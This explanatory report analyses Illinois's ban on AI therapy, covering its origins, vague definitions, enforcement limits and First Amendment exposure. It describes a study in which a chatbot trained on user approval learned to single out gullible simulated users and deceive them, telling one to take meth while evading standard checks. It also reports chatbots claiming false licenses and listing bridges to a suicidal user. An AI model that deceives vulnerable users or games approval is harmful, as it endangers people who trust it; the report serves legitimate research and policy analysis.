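# Criticisms of Bob Morgan's AI Therapy Ban in Illinois

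## What does the Illinois law forbid, and why did Bob Morgan propose it?

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (the Act), an Illinois law in force since August 1, 2025, allows only people with a state license to provide therapy and forbids them from handing that work over to artificial intelligence. The press mostly calls it a ban on AI therapy. Illinois was early to pass such a law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026: Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

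Bob Morgan, a Democratic state representative from Deerfield, filed the proposal as House Bill 1806 in January 2025 and was its lead sponsor. He chairs the House Health Care Licenses Committee, which held the bill's first hearing.

### Where the bill came from

In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, Morgan recalled that a group of social workers had asked him to look into AI therapy bots. He then heard "story after story" of apps giving bad and sometimes dangerous advice to people dealing with addiction, psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

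Besides supplying stories, the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-Illinois) described the bill as its own initiative in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support* and ran a letter-writing campaign for it. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (the Department), which licenses therapists and now enforces the Act, advised on the text. Morgan filed the two House amendments that added most of the bill's detail on AI.

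In March 2025, Aubrey's *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care* reported two arguments that Morgan made in committee. He said the social workers' association was receiving more and more reports from users of online therapy services who had not known they were talking to a chatbot. He also argued that AI cannot exercise ethical judgment, recognize a person in crisis, or adjust to tone of voice and body language, as clinicians are trained to do. When the bill passed, he added that chatbots carry "no malpractice liability". NewDEAL's *Illinois Representative Bob Morgan Regulates AI Use in Mental Health* reproduces a statement he made to Mashable after the signing, about "horror stories" in which people in crisis had unknowingly turned to AI and been pushed toward dangerous, even lethal, behavior.

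This evidence is mostly second-hand. Morgan was relaying what the association (NASW-IL) or individual therapists had told him, and in these statements he gave no count of cases and named no product. The association's campaign page, *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, was more specific, citing a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and an exchange in which Google's chatbot Gemini told a user to "please die". But the association wanted to ban chatbots marketed as mental health providers, and neither case involved one. Gemini is a general chatbot that is not sold as therapy, and the boy's case matches a Florida lawsuit over Character.AI, an app for conversation with invented characters.

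Morgan and his allies also openly sought to protect the profession. He told the House that the bill would keep licensed providers from "getting usurped by those bots". The association warned its members that the integrity of their profession was at risk. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) listed protecting the jobs of behavioral health providers among the law's benefits. The Act's statement of purpose mentions only the people who seek therapy.

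The Department traced part of the bill's background to a March 2024 hearing that Morgan's committee held with the House Insurance Committee. Experts there warned that AI is only as good as its training data and that regulators should not treat it as a cheap substitute for expert care. But the hearing was about health insurance, as Citizen Newspaper Group's *Health Care Licenses/Insurance Committees Hold Joint Subject Matter Hearing On AI* shows, and the experts were talking about medicine in general.

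### The chatbot that recommended methamphetamine

The example most often associated with the law is a therapy chatbot that told a recovering addict to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. It probably didn't prompt the bill, though it is often described as one of the harms that did. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) was published on May 31, the day after the legislature's last vote. The Department, rather than Morgan, took the example from that article and put it in the official announcement.

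Morgan told Marketplace a similar story about a therapist who reported that a chatbot had urged an addicted user to keep taking drugs, on the grounds that "it felt good in the moment". It is impossible to tell from his account whether this was a real client or a retelling of the published example.

The published example comes from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to win its users' approval. They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test situations, and had it answer tens of thousands of invented users. In the therapy setting, each user described a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence, and the chatbot gave a single reply.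 A second language model played the user and rated the reply thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot toward the replies that earned approval, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for going along with them, and within a few rounds it was encouraging behavior it had initially discouraged. The researchers then made the setup more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward bad advice. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to identify and mislead them while giving everyone else sensible answers. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect it.

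"Pedro", the recovering addict, was one of the invented users. Carroll told the Post that the chatbot advised Pedro to take the drug only when its stored notes described him as dependent on its guidance. No patient received this advice, and no company was selling the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no tests with real people because of cost and ethics.

The worry is still fair. The Post reported that versions of the same methods were used in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew that spring because it had made the system too agreeable. But the harm in the experiment came from training on user approval, and a developer can train any chatbot that way, whether or not it is called a therapist. The Act regulates who may offer therapy and has no rule about how developers train their models.

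### Two prohibitions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* contains two bans, and much of the confusion about the law comes from treating them as one.

Section 20(a) prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy or psychotherapy services to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The ban applies equally to people who practice as therapists without a license or after losing one, a loophole NASW-Illinois had also campaigned to close.

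Section 20(b) binds licensed professionals only. They may not let AI do any of four things:

- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, which roughly means clinical or professional interaction meant to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioral concern;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
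- detect emotions or mental states.

Under the rule on treatment plans, a therapist may apparently let software draft a plan and then approve it. The rule on detecting emotions, which Morgan added by amendment, has no similar exception. Read literally, it forbids a therapist to use a program that flags signs of distress in a transcript, even if the therapist checks every flag.

Some cases show how the two sections fit together. A company that sells a chatbot as a therapist, with no licensed professional conducting the sessions, violates section 20(a). A psychologist who gives clients a chatbot to talk through their depression with between appointments violates section 20(b). Hiring a psychologist to supervise the company's chatbot would probably not rescue the company, because the psychologist would then be letting AI communicate with clients. And a person who opens ChatGPT at two in the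 morning to write about a divorce violates nothing, since the Act places no duty on people looking for help. (Whether ChatGPT's maker is "offering" therapy at that moment is a harder matter.)

The Act's list of licensed professionals covers psychologists, social workers, several kinds of counselor, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. Morgan's second amendment removed physicians from the list, so section 20(b) restricts psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists. Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation argues that this exemption was deliberate, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Read literally, section 20(a) would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, because they are not "licensed professionals" under the Act. The Illinois State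 Medical Society, which Morgan counted among the bill's supporters, is unlikely to have wanted that.

### What the Act still allows

Licensed professionals may use AI for two kinds of work if they keep full responsibility for everything the system does and for how it uses data. Administrative support covers scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims and routine messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support, which is closer to therapy itself, covers keeping client records and therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data to track a client's progress (a licensed professional must review the analysis), and finding outside resources or referrals.

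Therapists who record or transcribe a session must get the client's written consent before using AI for supplementary support. They must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client can withdraw consent later. Clicking to accept general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent, and neither does closing a pop-up window or agreeing because of deception.

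The Act does not cover religious counseling, peer support from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, or self-help and educational material that is open to the public and does not claim to offer therapy. Morgan seems to have meant this self-help material when he said, in the IDFPR announcement, that residents would keep their "relaxation and calming apps". The Department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

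### The votes, and the critics who came later

No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025) records these steps:

| Date (2025) | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | House passes the bill | 105–0 |
| May 22 | Senate passes it with an amendment | 56–0 |
| May 30 | House accepts the Senate's amendment | 112–0, one member voting present |
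| August 1 | Governor JB Pritzker signs it | In force the same day |

Morgan told the House in April that he knew of no opposition to the therapy bill, according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2025). That is a little surprising, because his other AI bill that session, which would have limited health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage, was contested. Aubrey reported that the state Chamber of Commerce and the ACLU of Illinois, among others, opposed it, and that it got through committee by only 11 votes to 6. Interest groups were evidently following Morgan's AI bills, but the makers of therapy apps either were not following them or did not speak up.

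As far as the public record shows, the main criticisms came after the legislature had voted. In June 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, Neil Parikh, a cofounder of Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, told The Center Square that the bill would cut people in Illinois off from affordable care. After the signing, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association pointed out to Marketplace that bans of this kind don't cover general chatbots, though many people already turn to them for support. Popular Science made much the same complaint in its headline, *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots*.

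Critics argue that the Act defines therapy so loosely that companies and clinicians cannot tell what it forbids. They also argue that Illinois cannot realistically enforce it against general chatbots or against companies in other states and countries, and that it takes cheap, immediate help away from people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

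## Is the Act's definition of therapy clear enough to follow?

The definition is clear enough for products such as chatbots sold as therapists, which Illinois clearly forbids, but it is harder to apply to products that try to make people feel better without calling it therapy. The Illinois General Assembly defined therapy or psychotherapy services as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health", and most of the uncertainty comes from the word "improve".

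"Diagnose" and "treat" are clinical words, but "improve" is broader, because people's mental health can improve even if they aren't ill. Yoga classes and running clubs can improve it. The definition isn't limited to software or even to conversation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act's scope is broader than AI, so in principle the definition could cover a life coach as well as an app.

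Lawmakers never changed this definition of therapy. Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), as Morgan introduced it, had the same definition word for word, but its ban on companies did not mention AI. The version that passed added "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence" to that ban. A loose definition does little harm when it applies to a person who sees clients in an office, since that person usually knows whether they are practicing therapy, but it fits software badly because people use software for things its makers never planned.

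### Purpose, marketing or effect

The phrase "provided to improve" mental health could refer to what a service's maker intends, how the maker advertises it, or what effect it actually has. The grammar favors intention, since "provided to improve" normally means provided in order to improve. The advertising reading has some support too, because section 20(a) forbids companies from advertising therapy as well as providing it. The effect reading has the least support, because it would make a therapy app legal if it helped nobody and a coding chatbot illegal once it improved someone's mood.

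Section 35 exempts publicly available "self-help materials and educational resources" that are not presented as therapy. The table shows whether five products would count as therapy under each reading, and whether this exception would cover them.

| Product | Judged by purpose | Judged by marketing | Judged by effect | Would the self-help exception save it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Yes | Yes | If it helps | No |
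| Earkick | Probably | Yes as an "AI counselor", doubtful as a "chatbot for self care" | If it helps | Doubtful |
| Meditation app | Yes, if meant to relieve anxiety | No | If it helps | Almost certainly |
| Mood-tracking journal | Arguable | No | If it helps | Probably |
| ChatGPT | Probably not | No | If it helps | Doubtful |

Ash is easy to classify. Its maker marketed it as the "first AI designed for therapy", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, and the exception does not cover products that purport to offer therapy.

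Meditation apps appear to be legal, but only because of the exception. Axios reads the Act as leaving apps such as Calm alone, which fits Morgan's promise about calming apps. Confusingly, he called them "therapeutic" in the IDFPR announcement, even though the Act forbids AI therapy. A mood journal is probably legal for the same reason, at least when its maker sells it to the public. A therapist who gave clients the same journal could violate the Act if its software used AI to infer their mood from their entries, because section 20(b) forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect emotions.

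The exception covers a chatbot only if it counts as a "material" or a "resource", and the Act defines neither word. A book of breathing exercises plainly qualifies, but a program that responds to users and adjusts its advice to them looks more like a service.

The exception also suggests that marketing alone doesn't decide what counts as therapy. If a product counted as therapy only when its maker called it therapy, there would be no need to exempt products that make no such claim. So lawmakers seem to have thought that the definition covered some of them. This is weak evidence, though, because the Act excludes religious counseling and peer support both in the definition and in section 35, so this exception may be redundant too.

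On the most natural reading, the Act defines therapy by a service's purpose, then exempts self-help material from the ban depending on how it is marketed.

### Does the text cover ChatGPT?

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, published the best-known version of the vagueness objection in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (2025), two weeks after the signing. He asked what happens to services that inadvertently improve someone's mental health. ChatGPT was his main example, since OpenAI does not sell it as therapy but many people use it that way. He also asked about meditation apps, mood-tracking journals, and general-purpose AI systems that respond with empathy to upset users.

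Licensing laws treat medical advice, peer counseling, education and friendship as different things that different people provide. But someone who asks ChatGPT about symptoms of depression may get coping strategies and some comfort in the same reply. Rinehart thinks such a conversation falls into several of the law's categories at once, and that the Act gives regulators little help in classifying it.

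Inadvertent help would count as therapy only if the Act defined therapy by its effect, and the words "provided to" suggest it doesn't. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general tool, so the Act probably doesn't cover it in its ordinary form. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, similarly says in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that the Act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist, but people can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT.

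However, a maker's purpose can change. In the week after the signing, Axios reported that ChatGPT would start prompting users to take breaks during long sessions, and that OpenAI wanted it to help people weigh their options on personal questions instead of answering yes or no. Under a strict reading, a feature that a company adds to benefit its users' mental health is "provided to improve" it. The wording therefore leaves open the perverse possibility that safety features could move a general chatbot closer to the ban.

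The Act is even harder to apply to customized chatbots. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*, Stanford researcher Jared Moore complained about "licensed" therapy bots in the ChatGPT store. A bot with that label purports to offer therapy, so neither the self-help exception nor an appeal to ChatGPT's general purpose will protect it. But the Act doesn't settle who is offering the therapy, which could be the person who set up the bot, OpenAI, or both.

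### Earkick's change of label

Rinehart's objection is stronger against products that their makers design for emotional support but describe as something milder. The best-documented example is Earkick, a mental health app with a cartoon panda chatbot. Its chief executive and cofounder, Karin Andrea Stephan, said that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy", according to Shastri's *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* (2025), an Associated Press story. The company did not block users in Illinois.

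Earkick had changed how it described its panda chatbot more than once. At first, Stephan's team avoided calling it a therapist. When users began using the word in their reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would show up in searches. In late September 2025, it dropped therapy and medical terms again. The website, which had described the panda as "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey", now called it a "chatbot for self care".

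The new label may have made a forbidden product legal if marketing is what counts, but it changed very little if purpose counts, because the company was presumably still offering the panda to help people with their mental health. Stephan's defense that "we're not diagnosing" addresses only one of the definition's three verbs. The chatbot also nudges users toward a therapist if their mental health gets worse, which suggests both that Earkick doesn't regard it as a replacement for one and that the app is tracking users' mental health.

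Stephan has a commercial interest in calling the law muddy, and for the first two months it was fairly clear how the law applied to Earkick. The Act's list of licensed professionals includes three kinds of counselor, so advertising an "AI counselor" in August 2025 was a fairly obvious risk. The law's application became uncertain when Earkick switched to "self care". A lawyer advising the company after that change would have had to guess whether the Department gives more weight to an app's purpose or to what its website calls it. In the Daily Herald, Rinehart raised the related question of whether a disclaimer would be enough.

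### The list that mentions empathy

Some of the alarm about the Act comes from reading its definition of therapeutic communication instead of its definition of therapy. The definition of therapeutic communication has a long list of examples, including reflecting a client's thoughts or emotions, giving guidance meant to achieve mental health outcomes, and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. If companies could not offer any of that through AI, nearly every general chatbot would break the law every day.

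But the list does not apply to companies. The term matters mainly in section 20(b), which forbids licensed professionals to let AI communicate with their clients in this way. It also helps define the support tasks for which they may use AI. Section 20(a), the ban that covers companies, uses only the shorter definition of therapy, which doesn't mention empathy. Even for professionals, the list covers only communication "in a clinical or professional setting".

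Even a law firm and the state regulator have confused the Act's rules for licensed professionals with its rules for everyone else. Orrick's client alert, *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), says that AI tools used without a licensed professional may do only administrative and supplementary support. That can't be right, because the Act defines both as tasks that assist a licensed professional. Similarly, the IDFPR announcement described the Act as prohibiting "anyone" from using AI for therapeutic decision-making, but the specific rule on therapeutic decisions binds only licensed professionals.

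Professionals may use AI for supplementary support on recorded sessions if the client consents in writing. Rinehart also misdescribed this rule, writing that they may do so only for administrative tasks.

These mistakes are some evidence for the critics, since a law is hard for an app developer to follow if its own enforcer summarizes it loosely. Still, the text is fairly clear on this point, and a careful reader can get it right. But even a careful reader can't be sure what "improve" covers. A regulator might use the list to work out what lawmakers meant by therapy, in which case the reference to empathy would matter to companies after all.

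### Where the Act leaves physicians

Morgan's first draft listed "a licensed physician" among the licensed professionals. On March 12, 2025, the committee voted by voice to adopt an amendment that removed physicians, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The final list ends with any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

The Act's limits on AI don't apply to psychiatrists, but the Act also seems to take away their right to offer psychotherapy. This is most likely a drafting error. Someone probably wanted to leave physicians out of the Act altogether and did it by deleting them from the list of people who may provide therapy. The correct way to exempt them would have been to add a line to section 35, which sets out the Act's exceptions. Morgan did not explain the change in either of the House debates on the bill.

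Behavior analysts may have a milder version of the same problem. Morgan's first amendment removed them from the list. They may still qualify as other professionals whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, but the Act doesn't make clear whether they do.

Travis Gilly argues that the exemption for physicians is clear but in the wrong place. The Act sets unusually exact consent rules for therapists who use AI on recorded sessions. According to Gilly's abstract, reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, lawmakers wrote this standard and then exempted the profession most patients see. General practitioners also record psychiatric histories, hear about anxiety and adjust psychiatric drugs, and many now use software that listens to the visit and writes the notes. Gilly cites evidence that the share of patients who consent to such software falls from 81.6% to 55.3% when they learn what the tool is, where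 the audio goes and which companies are involved.

That figure is a good argument for telling patients more, and it makes the gap between the nurse and the psychiatrist hard to defend. But it has little bearing on whether a chatbot company can understand section 20(a), and it doesn't show why lawmakers made the exemption. Gilly infers from the Act's structure that they made it knowingly. That may be true of the consent rules, even if nobody intended to stop psychiatrists from practicing psychotherapy.

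### How Morgan and the Department have replied

Morgan has consistently described a narrower law than the one he wrote. "If you're an AI bot pretending to be a therapist, that is inappropriate", he told Marketplace. In IPM Newsroom's *New Illinois law looks to put guardrails on AI in mental health*, he said that the law targets businesses trying to start therapy chatbots, rather than people who turn to ChatGPT. That is his most direct answer about general chatbots, but it compares businesses with users, whom nobody had proposed to fine. Companies want to know whether OpenAI is one of the targeted businesses, and he implies that it isn't without quite saying so.

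Morgan made similar comments in the legislature. On April 7, 2025, the Republican representative Patrick Windhorst called the bill "fairly expansive" and asked how the state would enforce it. Morgan replied that the Department already steps in when people are falsely "holding themselves out to be a therapist or a psychologist", according to the Illinois House of Representatives transcript. He described the proposal as a "disclosure bill" that would also protect people looking for care. Another member, Ryan Spain, asked whether it dealt with AI "functioning in the role of a provider", and Morgan said it did.

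When the Illinois House took its final vote on May 30, Morgan again spoke of AI "pretending to be behavioral health counselors". According to the House transcript, he spent most of his short speech on the Senate's amendment, which had cut "systems" from "artificial intelligence systems" to keep the definition of AI consistent across Illinois law. Nobody in either debate asked what "improve" meant or mentioned ChatGPT.

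"Pretending" and "holding themselves out" both describe deception, and a law against deception would be easier to follow, but section 20(a) doesn't require deception. A company that clearly states that its product is a computer program, that no human is involved, and that it provides therapy for depression still breaks the law. The Act also lacks the disclosure rule for chatbots that Morgan's description might lead readers to expect. A court that found the definition ambiguous could use his speeches to narrow it, but courts generally start with the text.

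The Department's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., declined to discuss specific examples with the Daily Herald and said he would look at "the letter of the law". This does little to answer the charge of vagueness, because the letter of the law is what companies find unclear. A literal reading could also conflict with Morgan's assurances, since the text is broader than his account of it.

Treto told Shastri that therapy "is more than just word exchanges" and takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, which he thinks AI cannot yet truly replicate. If he is right, today's chatbots can only claim to provide therapy. That would fit Morgan's emphasis on pretending, but companies cannot rely on a remark to a reporter as if it were a rule.

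NASW-Illinois has also compared the Act to existing rules on professional titles. Its lobbyist, Kyle Hillman, told Axios that the state would quickly shut down someone who opened a corner shop and claimed to be a clinical social worker. The comparison fits Ash well, but it fits less well for a general chatbot, which is more like a shopkeeper who claims no title and just listens to customers' troubles.

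### Other ways to draw the line

Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for the app maker veisund, counted eighteen state laws on AI therapy and chatbots by late October 2026, six of them aimed at therapy or mental health. Those six include Utah's law but not Colorado's or Maine's, while Ruder lists Colorado and Maine but not Utah. The lists differ partly because Ruder was counting bans and Moen left out any law without an official text to check.

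One alternative is to regulate only what companies claim. In August 2025, New Jersey lawmakers were considering a bill that would forbid AI developers to advertise their systems as mental health professionals, according to the Daily Herald. The bill is close to the law Morgan describes in his speeches. A company could check its own website to see whether it complied, and it could also change its product's label, as Earkick did.

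California's proposal focuses on what the AI does. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* that Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the proposal, said AI may handle administrative work and support clinicians but may not practice psychotherapy. "Practice psychotherapy" sounds narrower than "improve mental health" and would be less likely to cover a meditation app. A developer would still need to know when a supportive conversation becomes psychotherapy.

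Rinehart prefers Utah's 2025 law, which regulates mental health chatbots through rules on disclosure, advertising and privacy instead of banning them. A vague definition does less damage there, because a company unsure whether the law covers it can make the disclosures anyway and stay in business, while in Illinois the cautious choice is to leave the state. The definition of therapy matters even less under the twelve companion chatbot laws in Moen's survey, which require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to refer people in crisis to help, whether or not the conversation is therapy.

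## Can Illinois enforce the Act against general chatbots and companies elsewhere?

Illinois can probably enforce the Act against an American company that openly sells a chatbot as a therapist. It will have much more trouble with general chatbots and with developers abroad. It must also take into account a March 2026 U.S. Supreme Court ruling that talk therapy is protected speech.

### From complaint to fine

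Enforcement normally starts with a complaint. Treto told the Daily Herald that his staff would investigate complaints through the process they already use for licensed and unlicensed practitioners. The Act also lets the Department investigate any violation it suspects, so it could look for forbidden chatbots without waiting for a complaint. Treto didn't describe a plan to do so.

If the investigators find a violation, the Department holds a hearing and can then order the company to pay up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The company has 60 days to pay. Under the Act, the order counts as a judgment, so the Department can collect the money as if a court had ruled in its favor.

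The Act's enforcement section provides only for fines, which is less than Morgan promised when he told Marketplace that "we're going to shut that down", meaning bots that pretend to be therapists. The section doesn't let the Department order a company to stop or block its website, although other licensing laws may, and it doesn't give users a right to sue. Therapists who break the rules can also lose their licenses, which is usually far worse than a fine, but software companies have no such license.

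### What counts as one violation?

The Act doesn't define a violation, so the maximum fine depends almost entirely on what the Department counts as one. Suppose a therapy app has 1,500 users in Illinois. If offering the app to the public is a single violation, its maker owes at most $10,000. If each user is a separate violation, the maximum is 1,500 × $10,000, or $15 million. Counting every conversation would raise the maximum further.

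The wording gives some support to both ways of counting violations. Section 20(a) forbids companies to "offer" therapy "to the public", which sounds like one continuing act however many people sign up. But it also forbids them to "provide" therapy, and a company provides it to each user separately. IDFPR repeated the $10,000 figure in its announcement without explaining how it would count violations. A court might well be reluctant to uphold a $15 million fine under a law that doesn't say how to count them.

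Sara Gerke told IGPA that a maximum fine of $10,000 may not deter companies, and contrasted it with the much tougher penalties in European Union privacy and AI law. Her concern is fair if the Department counts one violation per company, because the fine would probably be less than the legal fees for fighting it. A fine of $15 million could ruin a start-up, though the largest AI companies could afford it. Morgan doesn't appear to have answered this criticism.

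### Disclaimers and invented licenses

The Act's text partly answers Rinehart's question about whether companies could comply by adding a disclaimer. A disclaimer can fix a product's advertising, but section 20(a) also forbids companies to provide therapy, whatever they call it. If the Department judges products by their purpose, a chatbot built to treat depression remains illegal even with a label that says "this is not therapy". A disclaimer is more useful for a borderline product, because the self-help exception covers only material that doesn't purport to offer therapy.

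Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, a law firm's note to clients, advised developers not to market their tools as "therapy" unless they intend them only for use under a licensed professional's supervision. Avoiding that label is easy and will probably keep many products out of trouble, because people are most likely to complain about a chatbot that is openly marketed as therapy. But relying on the exception for supervised tools is riskier than it sounds, because a professional's supervision probably wouldn't make an AI therapist legal.

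The value of a disclaimer is less clear when the chatbot contradicts it. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, after a state task force spent several months looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, described a similar test by the news organization Spotlight PA. A reporter gave invented symptoms to AI characters on companion and role-playing sites and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, claimed to be licensed to practice medicine in Pennsylvania and gave a false license number when asked.

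The Department could run the same test in Illinois by asking a chatbot whether it is a licensed therapist and saving the answer, which would be better evidence than most complaints provide. The company could reply that the chatbot was playing a character the user had requested, and in some of Spotlight PA's conversations the reporter did have to write the description that produced a doctor. But an invented license number is hard to excuse as role-play when the user has asked for medical advice.

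### General chatbots

The Act probably doesn't cover ChatGPT in its ordinary form, and the makers of general chatbots usually deny offering therapy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association complained to Marketplace that these platforms promise help with loneliness while stating in the fine print that they are not a therapeutic aid. Relying on complaints also makes enforcement harder, because the conversations are private and someone who feels better after one has no reason to report it to a licensing agency.

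Wright also told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support, which she called "a very human thing to do". She is probably right, but the Act doesn't penalize them for it, as Popular Science noted. Her objection is about how much the law can achieve, since Illinois could win every case it brought against therapy apps and just as many people could still confide in ChatGPT.

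### Companies outside Illinois

Section 20(a) applies to therapy offered "to the public in this State", so whether it covers a company depends on where the customers are. A company in San Francisco or Singapore breaks the law if it offers an AI therapist to people in Illinois, while a Chicago company that serves only people in Ohio apparently doesn't.

To fine a distant company, Illinois needs legal authority over it, which American courts generally recognize when a business has deliberately sought customers in a state. The Department can cite *Illinois v. Hemi Group* (2010), in which a federal appeals court let Illinois sue a New Mexico company that had sold cigarettes online to people in the state. The company refused to ship to New York, and the judges took this as a sign that it knew how to stay out of a state's courts. The same reasoning would apply to a therapy app that blocked users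 in Nevada but accepted them in Illinois.

Collecting the fine may be harder than imposing it. Illinois can pursue money that the company keeps in the state, but it would need help from another state's courts to reach money held elsewhere. The U.S. Constitution generally requires states to honor one another's court judgments, with an exception for penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal if it punishes a wrong against the public instead of compensating an injured person. A fine payable to the Department looks much like such a penalty, so a California court might refuse to enforce it.

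A large American company with customers and a reputation to protect would probably pay a penalty. The Department has much less leverage over a small developer abroad who offers a free chatbot and has no assets in the United States, because courts in other countries usually won't collect foreign penalties.

### The record so far

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the Act took effect, the Department appears to have announced no complaint, fine, rule or guidance under it, and the press appears to have reported none. A minor case could still have gone unnoticed in the Department's routine disciplinary reports. The Department does pursue unlicensed companies in other fields. For example, it announced action against unlicensed student loan debt relief companies and ordered restitution for their customers (IDFPR, 2026).

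The best evidence that the Act has had any effect comes from companies that obeyed it without being forced to. Within two weeks of the signing, Rinehart reported that Ash was blocking users in Illinois with a message saying that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois". In September 2025, Gerke said that some apps had apparently pulled out and took this as a sign that the law was working. Earkick stayed in Illinois but changed its description.

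This is real compliance, and it cost the state almost nothing. But it is weak evidence of how companies willing to risk breaking the law will behave. Ash had a well-known product, was openly marketed as therapy and had much to lose, so one would expect it to leave. Without guidance from the Department, cautious companies may withdraw legal products while bolder ones keep selling illegal ones.

Withdrawing also becomes more expensive as more states pass bans. A start-up may be able to tolerate blocking users in one state, but Ruder counted seven states with bans by November 2026. Gerke observed that companies facing different state laws often follow the strictest one everywhere. Companies could also challenge the bans in court, and their argument for doing so is stronger now than when Morgan's bill passed.

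### Chiles v. Salazar

Rinehart warned in August 2025 that a pending Supreme Court case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, could provide "a clear roadmap" for challenging the Act. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado, which forbids counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She uses only conversation in her counseling, and argued that Colorado's ban violated her First Amendment right to free speech.

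The lower courts had treated therapy as professional conduct that only incidentally involves speech, so Colorado only had to show that its law was rationally related to a legitimate purpose, an easy test to pass. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view 8 to 1 on March 31, 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn a counselor's words into conduct by relabeling them. The majority held that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it let counselors support a young client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one.

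Such a law has to survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that test, though there was a strong hint, according to SCOTUSblog, that the ban would fail.

The decision doesn't strike down the Act. Colorado's law restricted which views licensed counselors could express, while the Illinois law requires people who provide therapy to have a license, regardless of what advice they give. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which is different from dictating opinions. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law regulating the content of therapy without favoring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question".

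Still, Illinois can no longer rely on the argument that therapy is simply conduct. An appeal to tradition may not help much either, because Gorsuch also noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976. The lone dissenter, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, warned that the ruling would undermine the states' power to regulate medical care.

### A counselor who won against a licensing law

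Three months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), a case closer to the Illinois law. The judge held that the city could not require Elizabeth Brokamp, a counselor licensed in Virginia, to get a second license before treating clients in the city by video. The judge relied on *Chiles* to treat her work as speech, then applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. The city had to show that its rule addressed a real harm and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

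The city failed on both points. After years of litigation, it had no evidence of bad care by unlicensed counselors within its borders, and it could have recognized Virginia licenses. It also cited evidence from New York, where Brokamp had earlier lost a similar case, but that evidence consisted of letters from a professional association and a lobbyist, and the judge wasn't persuaded by it.

That should worry Illinois, because Morgan's public case for the bill rested largely on stories passed on by NASW-Illinois, and the Act states a purpose but includes no findings about harm. The state would do better to rely on research such as Jared Moore's April 2025 study, which the Daily Herald described. In that study, when told that a user had just lost a job and wanted to know about tall bridges in New York, several chatbots simply listed the bridges. A challenger could then point to Utah's disclosure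 and privacy rules as proof that a state can protect people without a ban, and Illinois would have to explain why disclosure isn't enough.

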